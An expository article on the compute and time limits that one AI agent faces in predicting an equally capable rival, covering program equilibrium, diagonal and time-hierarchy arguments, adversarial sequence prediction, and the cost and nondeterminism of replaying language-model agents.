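# Compute and time limits on one AI simulating a comparably capable AI

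## Why an AI would want to predict its rival, and what limits it

Simulating another agent means running its decision procedure, or a model of it, to learn which action it will take. People do this only loosely, by guessing at one another's motives, but anyone who has a program's code can run a copy of it. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, treat this as one way game theory for AI agents may differ from game theory for humans. Access to an agent's source code lets others predict it accurately, which could make it easier to trust.

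Prediction is hardest between agents of about equal ability. Two such AI agents, running on similar computers, may each want to know what the other will do before committing to an action. The agent that makes the prediction is the predictor, and the agent it predicts is the rival. In most of the cases below, each agent is both.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma

The motive for predicting a rival comes from the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, a standard game in which two players, A and B, each choose once, at the same time, whether to cooperate or defect. The payoffs below are from *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023), with A's payoff first in each cell.

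| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 3 by cooperating and 4 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting earns A one point more in either case, so it strictly dominates cooperating, and A can work this out without knowing anything about B. The table is symmetric, so B reasons the same way. Both defect and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each by cooperating. Neither gains by switching alone, since a player who cooperates while the other defects gets 0.

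Conitzer and Oesterheld describe two charitable funds, each with a final $10,000 to allocate. Both funds value a dollar spent against global warming at 2 units, but each values a dollar spent on cleaning its own town's streets at 3. If both give to the climate, each gets 40,000 units. If both clean their own streets, each gets 30,000. If one cleans its streets while the other gives to the climate, the first gets 50,000 and the second gets 20,000. These payoffs differ from those in the table but rank in the same order, and the outcome is the same, with both funds cleaning their own streets and neither giving to the climate.

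"Cooperate" is only a label for the action with these payoffs. Two pricing algorithms that cooperate in this sense may be colluding against their customers.

### What a prediction changes

Knowing the rival's move does not help by itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry shows this with David Hume's two farmers, whose corn ripens on different days and who could each help the other with the harvest. The second farmer sees what the first has done, but he does better by withholding his help either way. His payoff is 4 rather than 3 if the first farmer helped him, and 1 rather than 0 if not. The first farmer foresees this and withholds his help too, so both get 1, although each would have got 3 if both had helped.

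Instead of playing the best response, an AI can use conditional cooperation, which means cooperating if and only if it predicts that its rival will cooperate. Suppose A follows this rule and always predicts correctly. A's choice then always matches B's, so B gets 3 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, and neither player can exploit the other. B still cares only about its own payoff, but it now prefers to cooperate.

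The argument depends on what B expects A to do, so B has to know A's rule. If A hides it, B has no reason to think that A's action depends on its own, and the dominance argument still applies to B. B defects, A predicts this correctly and defects too, and each gets 1. The hidden rule only saves A from the payoff of 0. Caspar Oesterheld, who studies games between programs at Carnegie Mellon University, makes a related point in an interview with Filan (2026), *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*. A program that runs the other program and copies its action works well if its designer submits it first and the other designer can respond to it. The second designer then does best by submitting a program that cooperates.

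B must also believe that A will keep to the rule. Once A is sure that B will cooperate, A could drop the rule and collect 4 instead of 3. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the question of why anyone should expect a player to carry out an intention that the player would gain by ignoring. Human promises give little assurance of this, but B can get more by inspecting A's program, provided that the code B inspects is the code A actually runs.

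The philosopher Peter Danielson favours "reciprocal cooperation", cooperating only if the other player would answer cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection. Against a player who always cooperates, an agent following this rule defects and earns 4, instead of the 3 it would earn from plain conditional cooperation. But it has to make two predictions about its rival instead of one. Filan points out that when programs check both branches by simulating each other, the checks multiply into a large tree. Plain conditional cooperation is therefore more realistic for an agent short of compute.

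*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) defines precisely when such rules are stable. Each player submits a program, which can read the other player's program before choosing an action. U₁(p₁, p₂) is player 1's expected payoff when the players submit programs p₁ and p₂. The pair is a program equilibrium if U₁(p₁, p₂) ≥ U₁(q, p₂) for every program q that player 1 could have submitted, and if the same holds for player 2. This is a Nash equilibrium in which the players choose programs instead of actions, so neither player can gain by changing only their own program. Tennenholtz proved that mutual cooperation in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma can be the outcome of such an equilibrium, using a program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself.

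The concept allows cooperation but does not guarantee it. Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026, *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*). Unequal outcomes can also be equilibria. In Oesterheld's example, one player always cooperates and the other cooperates 60 percent of the time. With the payoffs above, the first player averages 1.8 and the second 3.4. The first player accepts this because the second player's program would defect if the first submitted any other program, leaving the first with at most 1.

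### Two negotiators with one unit of compute each

Program equilibrium assumes that the programs finish running. In an example where compute is scarce, A and B are equally capable AI agents negotiating for two companies. Each will either honour a joint plan or exploit the other's good faith, with the payoffs in the table. Each has a compute budget of one unit, which is the total number of operations it can spend on the decision, and both must act at the same deadline. A real negotiation does not come with a payoff table, so each agent also needs compute to work out what the plan is worth and what it would do without the plan.

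*Deliberation in Equilibrium* (Larson and Sandholm, 2000) analyses a closely related situation. Two delivery companies each have a routing problem too hard to solve exactly, and they could save mileage by pooling their vehicles. Until a deadline, each company's agent spends every time step improving its own routes, the other company's routes, or the pooled plan. At the deadline, one agent makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer. An agent that knows it will only receive the offer does best to spend all its steps on its own routes, because they determine what it can fall back on if the talks fail. The agent making the offer may have reason to work on its opponent's problem, but only when it is uncertain how good the opponent's fallback is. These agents work on each other's routing problems and do not run each other's code, but simulating a rival involves the same trade-off, since it is worthwhile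 only if it helps an AI's own decision more than spending the same effort directly on that decision would.

Suppose A uses *s* of its one-unit budget to predict B and *d* to make its own decision, so that *s* + *d* is at most 1. A full simulation repeats B's entire decision computation on the actual input. If B uses its whole unit, then *s* = 1 and *d* = 0, so A learns what B will do but has nothing left to judge the plan or act on what it has learned. If B needed only half a unit, A would have the other half left after simulating it. The difficulty therefore arises because B is A's equal and uses its full budget, whereas A could simulate a much weaker system with a small part of its own.

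B may also be simulating A. In that case, A's copy of B starts a copy of A, which starts another copy of B, and so on without end. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes a way to stop the regress, in which each program has a small chance of cooperating without simulating the other.

An agent that hasn't finished its prediction by the deadline still has to act. For programs that never halt, *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) allows for a default action such as defection. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) shows how much the default matters, using programs that search for proofs about each other up to a fixed length. One program cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. With a limit of ten characters, it cooperates with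 a program that always defects, because even that takes more than ten characters to prove, and it gets a payoff of 0. With a limit of a billion characters, it finds the proof and defects. The opposite design defects unless it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. No opponent can exploit it, as long as its proof system proves only true statements, but it also defects against a willing partner if it can't prove within the limit that the partner will cooperate.

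Conditional cooperation defaults to the cautious choice, defection, unless the AI predicts that its rival will cooperate. A late prediction therefore does as much harm as a bad one. If A and B would both have cooperated but neither finishes its prediction in time, both defect and each gets 1.

### Compute, time and access

An AI trying to predict its rival may run out of operations, run out of time or lack the rival's code, and these are three different problems. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) draws the same division from Herbert Simon's idea of bounded rationality, which holds that real agents work with limited information, computational resources and time.

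If A has ten units of compute, spread over ten machines no faster than B's, and the same deadline as before, it can run a full copy of B on one machine and work on its own decision on the others. Compute is then no longer the limit. But if each step of B's reasoning needs the result of the one before, ten machines can't finish it any sooner than one. A copy that starts when B starts will finish when B does, at the deadline, which is too late for A to use the answer. Extra machines save time only where B's work splits into independent parts. If A instead has an extra day but only one unit of compute, the copy finishes hours before the deadline but uses all of A's compute, leaving none for A's own decision.

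Larson and Sandholm distinguish agents whose computation is free but limited from agents who can buy as much as they like. The one-unit budget is an example of the first case. Kovařík and colleagues study the second, in games where a player pays a fixed cost to learn the other's action.

A predictor may have its rival's full code or weights (the numbers a neural network learns in training), may only be able to query a copy, or may know only that the rival belongs to the same model family. Duclaux and colleagues represent these levels of access with a function that takes the program the rival submitted and returns the predictor's belief about it. Under full transparency, the belief puts all its probability on the true program. If the function returns the same belief whatever the rival submits, the predictor learns nothing, and the game is the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma. In their experiments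 with that game, more transparency raised both the amount of cooperation that an equilibrium could sustain and the amount that emerged under replicator dynamics, a model in which strategies that earn more than average spread through a population.

An AI doesn't have to give its rival access to its code. Oesterheld observes that trading firms have good reason to hide how their algorithms work, because one trader's gain is another's loss. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players can gain by cooperating, so a player may reveal its code to make that possible. From here on, we assume that A has B's code or weights, or can at least query a copy of B. The remaining limits are compute and time, since A has to learn B's action with less compute and in less time than B takes to choose it.

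One way to predict B with less compute is to build a simplified model of it that keeps only what bears on whether B cooperates. Another is partial simulation, which means running B's first steps, or a shallower version of its search, and guessing the rest. Sampling means running or querying B several times to estimate how often it takes each action. This suits a rival whose policy (the rule that maps observations to actions) is partly random, since a single run would show only one of B's possible actions. Several full runs take more compute than one, so sampling saves compute only when each run is short, and it saves time only when the runs can happen in parallel or before the negotiation starts.

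The remaining option is for B to make itself easy to predict. Cooper and colleagues warn that proving anything about the output of a large neural network may be difficult or impossible, and running one also takes a lot of compute. B could instead arrange its code so that a short, readable part determines whether it cooperates, and keep the heavy computation in the rest. B has a reason to do this because, as Critch and colleagues point out, the program that defects unless it can prove cooperation rewards only opponents whose cooperation it can verify. It defects even against an opponent that would have cooperated if that opponent's code is too tangled to verify.

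## Why there is no general shortcut for predicting an equal

No general shortcut exists that would let A avoid a full simulation. Such a shortcut would have to predict every possible rival correctly while using less compute than the rival does. The proof relies on a rival that works out what A will predict and then does the opposite. Philosophers were arguing about such agents as early as the 1960s.

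### An agent that acts against every prediction

Michael Scriven's *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1965) begins with predictions that fail because people find out about them. In one example, an insurance agent turns down a driver's application for collision cover. The driver infers that the agent expects another accident, takes more care and proves the agent wrong. A predictor can usually avoid this by keeping its prediction secret, but Scriven argued that secrecy does not help against an opponent who can work out the prediction independently.

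In Scriven's argument, A has to infer B's choice from a body of information. B has at least two options and cares more about making A's prediction false than about which option it ends up with. An agent with this motive is an evader, which Scriven calls a "contrapredictive". B also knows what information A has and has enough computing power to draw any conclusion from it before the choice is due.

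Suppose the information implies that B will choose option 1, and both A and B draw that conclusion from it. A predicts option 1, but B chooses option 2. The conclusion is false, so some of the information must be false. If all of the information is true, it cannot imply any prediction of B's choice.

B could also choose at random. With two options, a coin toss makes A's prediction wrong half the time and takes almost no computation. Duplicating A's prediction and acting against it makes the prediction wrong every time, but may take a great deal of computation. Scriven noted that a programmer could easily build the evader's motive into a computer, but his argument assumes that the computer has enough power to act on it.

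### Both agents need enough compute

David Lewis and Jane Shelby Richardson, in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), accept much of this but raise an objection about compute. They agree, for instance, that A gains nothing by expecting the reversal and predicting option 2, because B duplicates A's final prediction however many times A revises it.

Scriven gives B enough compute to repeat A's reasoning, but A needs enough compute too. If A fails only because it runs out of time, B may still be predictable in principle. The argument therefore works only if both agents have enough compute to finish. But the more B computes, the more compute A needs to predict it, and the more A computes, the more B needs to repeat A's reasoning. Scriven assumed that some pair of compute budgets would be enough for both. Lewis and Richardson call this assumption the Compatibility Premise and see no reason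 to accept it.

They draw two diagrams with the predictor's compute on the vertical axis and the evader's on the horizontal axis, so that each point is a pair of budgets. One region contains the points where the predictor can finish, and another contains those where the evader can finish duplicating the prediction. In the first diagram the premise is true, and the regions overlap in the upper right, where both budgets are large. In the second diagram the premise is false, and the regions never overlap, however large the budgets. The outcome depends on who finishes:

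| | B finishes | B does not finish |
|---|---|---|
| **A finishes** | B does the opposite of the prediction (possible only in the first diagram) | A predicts B correctly |
| **A does not finish** | A can only guess, and B duplicates the guess and acts against it | Both guess, and A may be right by luck |

Suppose A and B each try to predict the other by simulating it in full. Each can finish only if it has more compute steps than the other, so only the agent with more compute can finish. If they have the same number of steps, neither finishes and both have to guess.

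Suppose A had a general shortcut that correctly predicted any rival in half the rival's steps. If B has one unit of compute, the prediction takes half a unit, so B can run the same prediction about itself and use the remaining half to do the opposite. Both agents finish, as in the first diagram, but the prediction is false, so the shortcut does not work for every rival.

Lewis and Richardson attribute the appeal of the Compatibility Premise to an ambiguity. For any given evader, some predictor has enough compute to finish its calculation, and for any given predictor, some evader does. This does not imply that a predictor and an evader matched against each other could both have enough.

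Scriven could instead assume an evader with no limit, that delays its choice until it has duplicated the prediction or found that the predictor will never finish. No predictor could beat it. Lewis and Richardson reply that an evader may have any limit, however high, but must have one. If the evader can be unlimited, so can the predictor, and then each waits for the other and neither ever stops. A deadline rules this case out. A penalty for delay effectively does too, as in the computer scientist Lance Fortnow's model of discounted computation time, where payoffs shrink the longer a program runs.

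### Whether the evader has to see the prediction

An evader needs very little compute if A tells it the prediction. Takács's *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will* describes a machine with a red bulb and a blue bulb, one of which will light at noon. At 11:59 a predictor has to press a button of the colour it expects. A simple circuit detects which button the predictor pressed and lights the other bulb. The predictor will be wrong even if it has unlimited computing power and complete knowledge of the circuit.

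Stefan Rummens and Stefaan Cuypers, whose 2010 account Takács summarises, attribute the problem to the prediction's effect on the machine. A correct prediction P has to equal the event E, but the circuit makes E equal to not-P, and no value of P satisfies both. In their view, this contradiction requires the predictor to be part of the same physical world as the machine, the prediction to reach the machine, and the machine to act against it. If the prediction never reached the machine, it could be correct. Lewis and Richardson's diagrams don't cover this circuit, because it does not need to duplicate any calculation. Likewise, in conditional cooperation, if A acts on its prediction before B chooses and B sees what A did, B can defeat the prediction however little compute B has.

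Victor Gijsbers disagrees with Rummens and Cuypers about the source of the problem. As Takács reports his argument, B can defeat a prediction without receiving it if B can run the algorithm that produces it, because any predictor using that algorithm will then give the same wrong answer, wherever it is. Gijsbers derives this from Alan Turing's proof that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to determine, for every program and input, whether the program eventually stops. Dorst summarises the proof in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*. If a program could solve the problem, a programmer could write a second program that uses the first to predict whether the second will stop, and then does the opposite.

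Takács concludes that no deterministic system can be predictable, even to an omniscient predictor. Turing's theorem makes the weaker claim that no single program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will stop. Many programs obviously do stop. According to Takács, Rummens has replied that Gijsbers's construction is artificial mathematics with no bearing on physical agents. That objection has less force for AI systems, which are themselves programs.

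Another reason the halting problem doesn't settle the matter for A and B is that it concerns programs that may run forever, while an AI with a deadline always stops. Anyone with enough time can run it and see what it does. *Does deliberation limit prediction? (2019)* separates the contradiction into three assumptions: that one process predicts every process correctly, that a second process does the opposite of any prediction about itself, and that the second successfully runs the first as part of its own decision. Without time limits, a programmer can satisfy the last two, so the perfect predictor cannot exist. With a deadline, B may not have time to run A's predictor, so a proof about agents with limited compute has to count the computation steps.

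### The diagonal argument with a time limit

Let P be any predictor that takes a program's code and an input, and within *t* steps outputs "cooperate" or "defect" as its prediction of what that program will do on that input. The following construction produces a rival that P gets wrong:

1. Write a program D that takes the code of some program *x* as its input.
2. Have D run P to predict what *x* does when its input is its own code.
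3. If P outputs "cooperate", D defects. If P outputs "defect", D cooperates.
4. Give D its own code as input. D now runs P to predict D's own action on this input, and then does the opposite.

Whatever P outputs about D in step 4 is wrong. Mathematicians call this a diagonal argument because it uses the diagonal of a table that lists programs down the side and their codes along the top. D does the opposite of what P predicts for every cell on the diagonal. One of those cells is for D running on its own code, so P cannot be right about that case.

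D contains P as a subroutine, so it takes *t* steps plus a few more to copy the input and reverse the answer. If B has one unit of compute and A's predictor uses 0.9 units, B has enough compute to run D. A could add a special rule for D, but the result would be a new predictor, and the same four steps would produce a new rival that it predicts wrongly. A predictor that is right about every rival with a one-unit budget must therefore sometimes use almost a full unit.

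A can always succeed by using more compute. In 1966, Fred Hennie and Richard Stearns proved that a universal machine, which can run any program from its code, can simulate T steps of any other machine in at most *c* T log T steps, where *c* depends on the simulated machine. Their proof applies to Turing machines with several tapes, a standard mathematical model of a computer. The log T factor arises because the universal machine has a fixed number of tapes but must simulate machines with any number of them. For a trillion steps, log T (to base 2) is about 40. An AI running a copy of its rival on the same kind of hardware avoids this overhead, so the copy takes about T steps.

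The four-step construction needs a different rival for each predictor. The time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns introduced in 1965, gives a single problem that no predictor can solve within a given time limit. Its standard modern form compares two limits, f(n) and g(n), on the number of steps for an input of length n. Both must be time-constructible, which roughly means that a machine can compute the limit without exceeding it. If f(n) log f(n) divided by g(n) tends to zero as n grows, then some yes-or-no problem can be solved in time proportional to g(n) but not in time proportional to f(n). For example, a machine can solve more problems in n² (log n)² steps than in n² steps.

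The proof uses a universal evader, a program that reads a predictor's code, simulates the predictor on that code for up to about g(n) steps, and reverses its answer. The gap between f and g must allow for the extra steps the simulation takes, which is why log f(n) appears in the condition. The theorem does not depend on any unproved conjecture about which problems are hard, so no new algorithm can overturn it.

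The universal evader has a time limit, so Lewis and Richardson's point still holds. A predictor with sufficiently more than g(n) steps can predict the evader by running it. A faster predictor must be wrong on some inputs, but the theorem allows it to be right on most of them. The theorem also concerns how time grows with the length of the input, so it does not give the number of operations one particular AI system needs to predict another.

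### How much larger a predictor has to be

The same reversal trick gives a lower limit on the length of a predictor's program. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), Shane Legg studied programs that read the first bits of an infinite binary sequence and predict the next one. A predictor learns to predict a sequence if it makes no mistakes after some point. The complexity of a sequence is the length in bits of the shortest program that writes it. K(p), the complexity of a predictor p, is the length of the shortest program that makes the same predictions.

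Legg proved that if a predictor p learns to predict every sequence of complexity at most n, then p's own complexity, K(p), is greater than n − c, where c is a constant that does not depend on n or p. For any predictor, there is a sequence in which each term is the opposite of what the predictor expects, so it is wrong at every step. A program can generate this sequence by running the predictor and reversing its output, so the program is only slightly longer than the predictor. If p were much shorter than n bits, its sequence would have complexity at most n, and p would have to learn to predict a sequence that it always gets wrong.

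Making predictions at random does not solve the problem. A program can simulate a random predictor many times, estimate which bit the predictor is less likely to choose, and output that bit, so the predictor does little better than a coin toss. Legg adds that the basic argument also works for measures of complexity that include computation time, since flipping one bit takes hardly any time.

Legg also showed that a predictor only slightly longer than n bits can succeed, but his construction is extremely slow because it runs all programs of up to n bits in parallel, about 2.5 × 10³⁰ of them for n = 100. His predictors need this search because they receive only a sequence, not the program that generates it. When A has B's code, a short universal simulator is enough to predict B, because the input already contains the information that Legg's predictor must contain. A is then limited by the time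 the simulation takes.

*Adversarial Sequence Prediction* (Hibbard, 2008) turns Legg's setting into a contest between a predictor and an evader. In each round, both output one bit after seeing the other's earlier bits. The predictor wins if the bits match, and the evader wins if they differ. Hibbard proved that, for any computable, increasing time limit f, some predictor eventually wins every round against every evader that stays within f, and some evader does the same against every predictor that stays within f.

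His predictor runs every evader program of up to n bits for up to f(n + 1) steps each. It discards those that don't match the evader's moves so far and uses one of the rest to predict the next move. His evader runs the same program with its output reversed. These two programs cannot both stay within f, because each would then have to win all the later rounds against the other. Each is sure to win only against opponents that have less time than it does.

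Hibbard concludes that the contest is an arms race in computing resources. His proof uses a huge advantage, since the number of programs to run doubles with each extra bit of length, and it does not establish how small an advantage would be enough. He also ran experiments with simple programs that learned their opponent's behaviour in lookup tables, which grew when a program won and shrank when it lost. Over a wide range of settings, one program ended up with all the resources and kept them, which may be partly because winning gave it a larger table. When the programs made random choices more often, neither could keep all the resources, and truly random play wins half the rounds against any opponent.

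He later based a measure of intelligence on this contest. As *Measuring Intelligence and Growth Rate* (2021) describes it, the measure groups evaders into numbered levels of increasing difficulty. An agent's score is the highest level at which it learns to predict every evader.

Elchanan Ben-Porath's *Repeated Games with Finite Automata* (1991; journal version 1993) examined whether a moderate advantage helps. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of states. Its current state determines its action, and that state and the opponent's action determine its next state. Ben-Porath measured a machine's size by its number of states, which determines how much it can remember. He studied infinitely repeated zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss.

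In the game of matching pennies, for example, a predictor and an evader each choose heads or tails. The predictor wins one point from the evader if the choices match and loses one if they differ. If both choose at random, each averages zero. If the predictor could foresee every choice, it would win a point in every round.

Suppose the evader has n states and the predictor has Q(n) ≥ n states. Ben-Porath's main theorem is that if ln Q(n)/n tends to zero as n grows, the value of the repeated game tends to the value of the game played once. In matching pennies, the predictor's average gain therefore tends to zero. Every polynomial satisfies the condition, so even a predictor with n¹⁰ states gains almost nothing once n is large enough.

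The evader avoids prediction by choosing n actions at random in advance and repeating them in a cycle. During the first cycle, the predictor's state depends only on earlier actions, which contain no information about the next one. Any one state might still lead to good guesses about the next n actions by luck, but the chance of this shrinks exponentially as n grows. The predictor therefore needs exponentially many states for any of them to be likely to guess well.

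Ben-Porath also proved that if the predictor's number of states, Q(n), is greater than exp(c n ln n) for a suitable constant c, an evader with n states can do no better than if it had to announce each action in advance. The predictor has enough states to recognise which n-state automaton it faces from its moves, and then play the best response. Abraham Neyman and Joel Spencer (2008), in *Complexity and Effective Prediction*, found how large the predictor must be for prediction to succeed whatever the payoffs of the game. It needs about rⁿ states, where r is the smaller of the two players' numbers of actions. More exactly, the lower limit of (log Q(n))/n as n grows must be at least log r. In matching pennies this is about 2ⁿ states, which for n = 100 is about 10³⁰. The predictor's success does not jump suddenly at this size, since a predictor with around 1.999ⁿ states already wins nearly every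 round.

These enormous numbers apply when the evader chooses its automaton secretly and at random. Ben-Porath also shows that if the predictor knows which n-state automaton it faces, n states are enough to play the best response in every round. Knowing the rival's design can therefore help more than an exponential advantage in size. However, if B's code makes a random choice after A has read it, A can learn the odds from the code but not the choice itself.

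### Rivals that are not trying to evade

Each of these proofs needs only one rival that is hard to predict, usually an evader. In matching pennies, every player has a reason to evade prediction. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an evader would have to cooperate whenever A predicted that it would defect. A would then defect, so the evader would get 0 instead of the 1 it could get by defecting. An agent with the ordinary payoffs of this game does not meet Scriven's condition that B cares more about surprising A than about its other payoffs.

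The table below shows three possible rivals. A is a conditional cooperator, and B can work out A's prediction before it acts.

| B's rule | If A predicts "cooperate" | If A predicts "defect" | Predictions that would be correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the opposite of the prediction | B defects | B cooperates | None |
| Take the prediction as fixed and maximise its own payoff | B defects | B defects | "Defect" |
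| Cooperate if and only if A will | B cooperates | B defects | Either one |

The contradiction arises only in the first row. The rival in the second row would like A to predict cooperation, since it would then get 4 by defecting, but A can correctly predict that the rival will defect, and defect too. Against another conditional cooperator, A would be right whichever prediction it made, but both agents need to predict cooperation to get 3 each instead of 1.

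Limits on compute can help players cooperate. Ben-Porath mentions an earlier result by Neyman about the Prisoner's Dilemma repeated a fixed number of times. Players with unlimited strategies would defect in the last round, and therefore in the one before it, and so on back to the first. Neyman showed that limiting the size of the players' automata makes cooperation possible, even if the limit is very large. An automaton with too few states cannot count the rounds, so it cannot wait until the last round to defect.

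A can also use a predictor that sometimes outputs "don't know". Such a predictor can avoid ever being wrong, even though the diagonal argument rules out a low-compute predictor that outputs a correct prediction for every rival. The program that defects unless it can prove its opponent will cooperate works this way. Given D's code, it would find no proof and would defect.

Scriven accepted that people without the evader's motive, such as compulsive or rationally benevolent people, are often predictable even when they know the prediction. He also pointed out that less specific predictions are easier to get right. When an evader has many options, a predictor can be fairly confident that it will not choose a particular one, although it can't predict which one it will choose. A conditional cooperator needs to know only whether B cooperates, not the rest of B's plan.

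Legg gives an example of complicated behaviour that is easy to predict: an arbitrarily complex string of bits followed by zeros forever. A program that always predicts zero is far simpler than this sequence, yet it makes mistakes only during the initial string. Similarly, B might use all its available compute to work out the details of the joint plan but cooperate whatever it finds, and A could learn this from the line of code that fixes B's choice. Other rivals may take a lot of compute to predict, even when they aren't trying to evade prediction, if their decisions depend on a calculation that is computationally irreducible, meaning that no method reaches the result in substantially fewer steps.

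## Replaying a language-model agent before a deadline

No shortcut works for every rival, but A only has to predict B, and it may have enough time and compute for a full simulation. Most current AI agents run on large language models, which write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Such an agent usually writes out long reasoning before acting, and its choice depends on how that reasoning turns out. A full simulation therefore means running a copy of the model and having it write the reasoning again.

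### Operations, seconds and dollars

As a common rule of thumb, a model performs about two operations per active parameter for each token, one multiplication and one addition. Active parameters are the weights used for that token, which in many large models are only some of the total. The rule leaves out the compute for relating each token to earlier text, which grows as the text gets longer.

Suppose B has 100 billion active parameters and writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning before it decides. The replay then takes

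2 × (100 billion) × 20,000 = 4 × 10¹⁵ operations.

The replay also takes 200 seconds at 100 tokens a second. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so at full speed it would need only about 4 seconds. It can't reach that speed on a single replay because the model has to produce tokens one after another. Token 501 depends on the first 500, so the model can't start on it until it has finished token 500. For every token, the chips also have to read all of B's active weights from memory, which take up 200 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so in a single run they spend far more time moving weights than multiplying them.

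Operators use the spare capacity by processing many conversations in a batch, since one reading of the weights can serve several conversations. Extra chips therefore let A run more copies of B at once, but they barely shorten any one run. Operators already split large models across several chips so that the chips can share the work on a single token. However, the chips then have to exchange results at every layer, and beyond a certain number of chips these exchanges take as much time as the splitting saves.

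A model can read existing text much faster than it can write new text because it can process many tokens of finished text in parallel. In *DiFR*, a paper on how customers can check that an AI provider ran the model it advertised, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) note that this often gives three to five times the throughput. If B gave A its finished reasoning, A could quickly check whether B's model would have written it. But to predict B, A needs the reasoning before B has written it, so A's copy of B has to generate it token by token, at writing speed.

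Most current models generate fewer than 100 tokens a second. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measured 69 tokens a second for the fastest version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 71 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at its highest reasoning setting. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, Claude Opus 5 generates 52.8 tokens a second and has a fast mode that runs at about 2.5 times that speed.

| Model | Tokens a second | Time to write 20,000 tokens |
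|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 52.8 | 6 min 19 s |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 69 | 4 min 50 s |
| GPT-6 Astra | 71 | 4 min 42 s |
| Claude Opus 5, fast mode | about 132 | 2 min 32 s |

Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both have a list price of $50 per million output tokens, so a replay of 20,000 tokens costs $1, plus the price of the input.

Many decisions take more than 20,000 tokens. Claude Opus 5 can write up to 128,000 tokens in one response, and a response of that length takes about 40 minutes at its standard speed. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Fable 5.1 uses about 1.7 times as many output tokens per task as Fable 5 did. A newer model can still be faster. In simulations by OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra took about 40 minutes per task in OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol took about 75.

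A can gain time by running its copy faster than B runs. If B is Claude Opus 5 at standard speed and A pays for the fast mode, A's copy finishes 20,000 tokens almost four minutes before B does. But B can pay for the fast mode too, and use the time it saves to reason for longer. Speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass, can also speed up B as much as it speeds up A's copy.

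### Why a replay can end differently

A replay that finishes in time may still not show what B will do, partly because language models usually choose tokens at random. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature zero, the software always takes the most probable token.

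The random numbers come from a generator that always produces the same sequence from the same starting number, called the seed. If A knows B's seed, its copy can make the same draws. Karvonen and colleagues found that with a shared seed, over 98 percent of tokens matched between the provider and the checker. But the checker was reading the provider's finished text, so a mismatch at one token did not affect the next. In a replay, the copy continues from its own text, so after one mismatch it is reasoning from different words from B's. If each token had an independent 2 percent chance of a mismatch, only 13 percent of replays would match for the first 100 tokens.

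Tokens can differ even when the model, text and seed are the same, because computers round the results of their arithmetic, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) gives an extreme example. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because rounding removes the 0.1, but the answer is 0.1 if the two large numbers cancel first. A language model adds up long lists of numbers for every token. When two candidate tokens have almost the same probability, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model selects.

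Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model wrote 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens and diverged at the next, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". Replaying one of these runs would have reproduced its exact text less than 8 percent of the time.

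The answers differed because the server processed requests in batches of different sizes, and the software adds numbers in a different order depending on the batch size. A user can't control how busy the server is. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the relevant parts of the software so that the order no longer depended on the batch, and all 1,000 answers came out the same. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, the standard software took 26 seconds and the best version of the new software took 42, which is a considerable slowdown for an agent with a deadline.

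Reasoning models have more chances to diverge because they write much more. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the accuracy of one small reasoning model had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the 12 set-ups, and the length of its answer to the same question varied by about 9,000 tokens. For the two non-reasoning models, the standard deviation of accuracy was below 2 points. Calculating with 32-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones almost eliminated the variation, but it is slower.

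Even on the same chip, a model can produce different text when run in two different 16-bit formats. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) compared the two common ones, BF16 and FP16, and found that 49 to 100 percent of prompts led to different outputs, depending on the model and the task. The outputs began to differ where the top two tokens had nearly equal scores. In one model, the typical gap between those scores was about 0.00001 where the outputs split, compared with 5.9 at matched points where they agreed.

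A needs only B's final choice, which is often more stable than its wording. When Du and colleagues gave programming problems to a three-billion-parameter model, only 26 percent of its answers were identical in the two formats, yet the two programs got the same result, pass or fail, on 98 percent of the problems. But on school mathematics problems, 19 percent of the same model's final answers switched between right and wrong. Replays with different wording will probably all end in cooperation if B has a strong reason to cooperate. If its decision is close, some may end in defection, and A would have to fall back on sampling.

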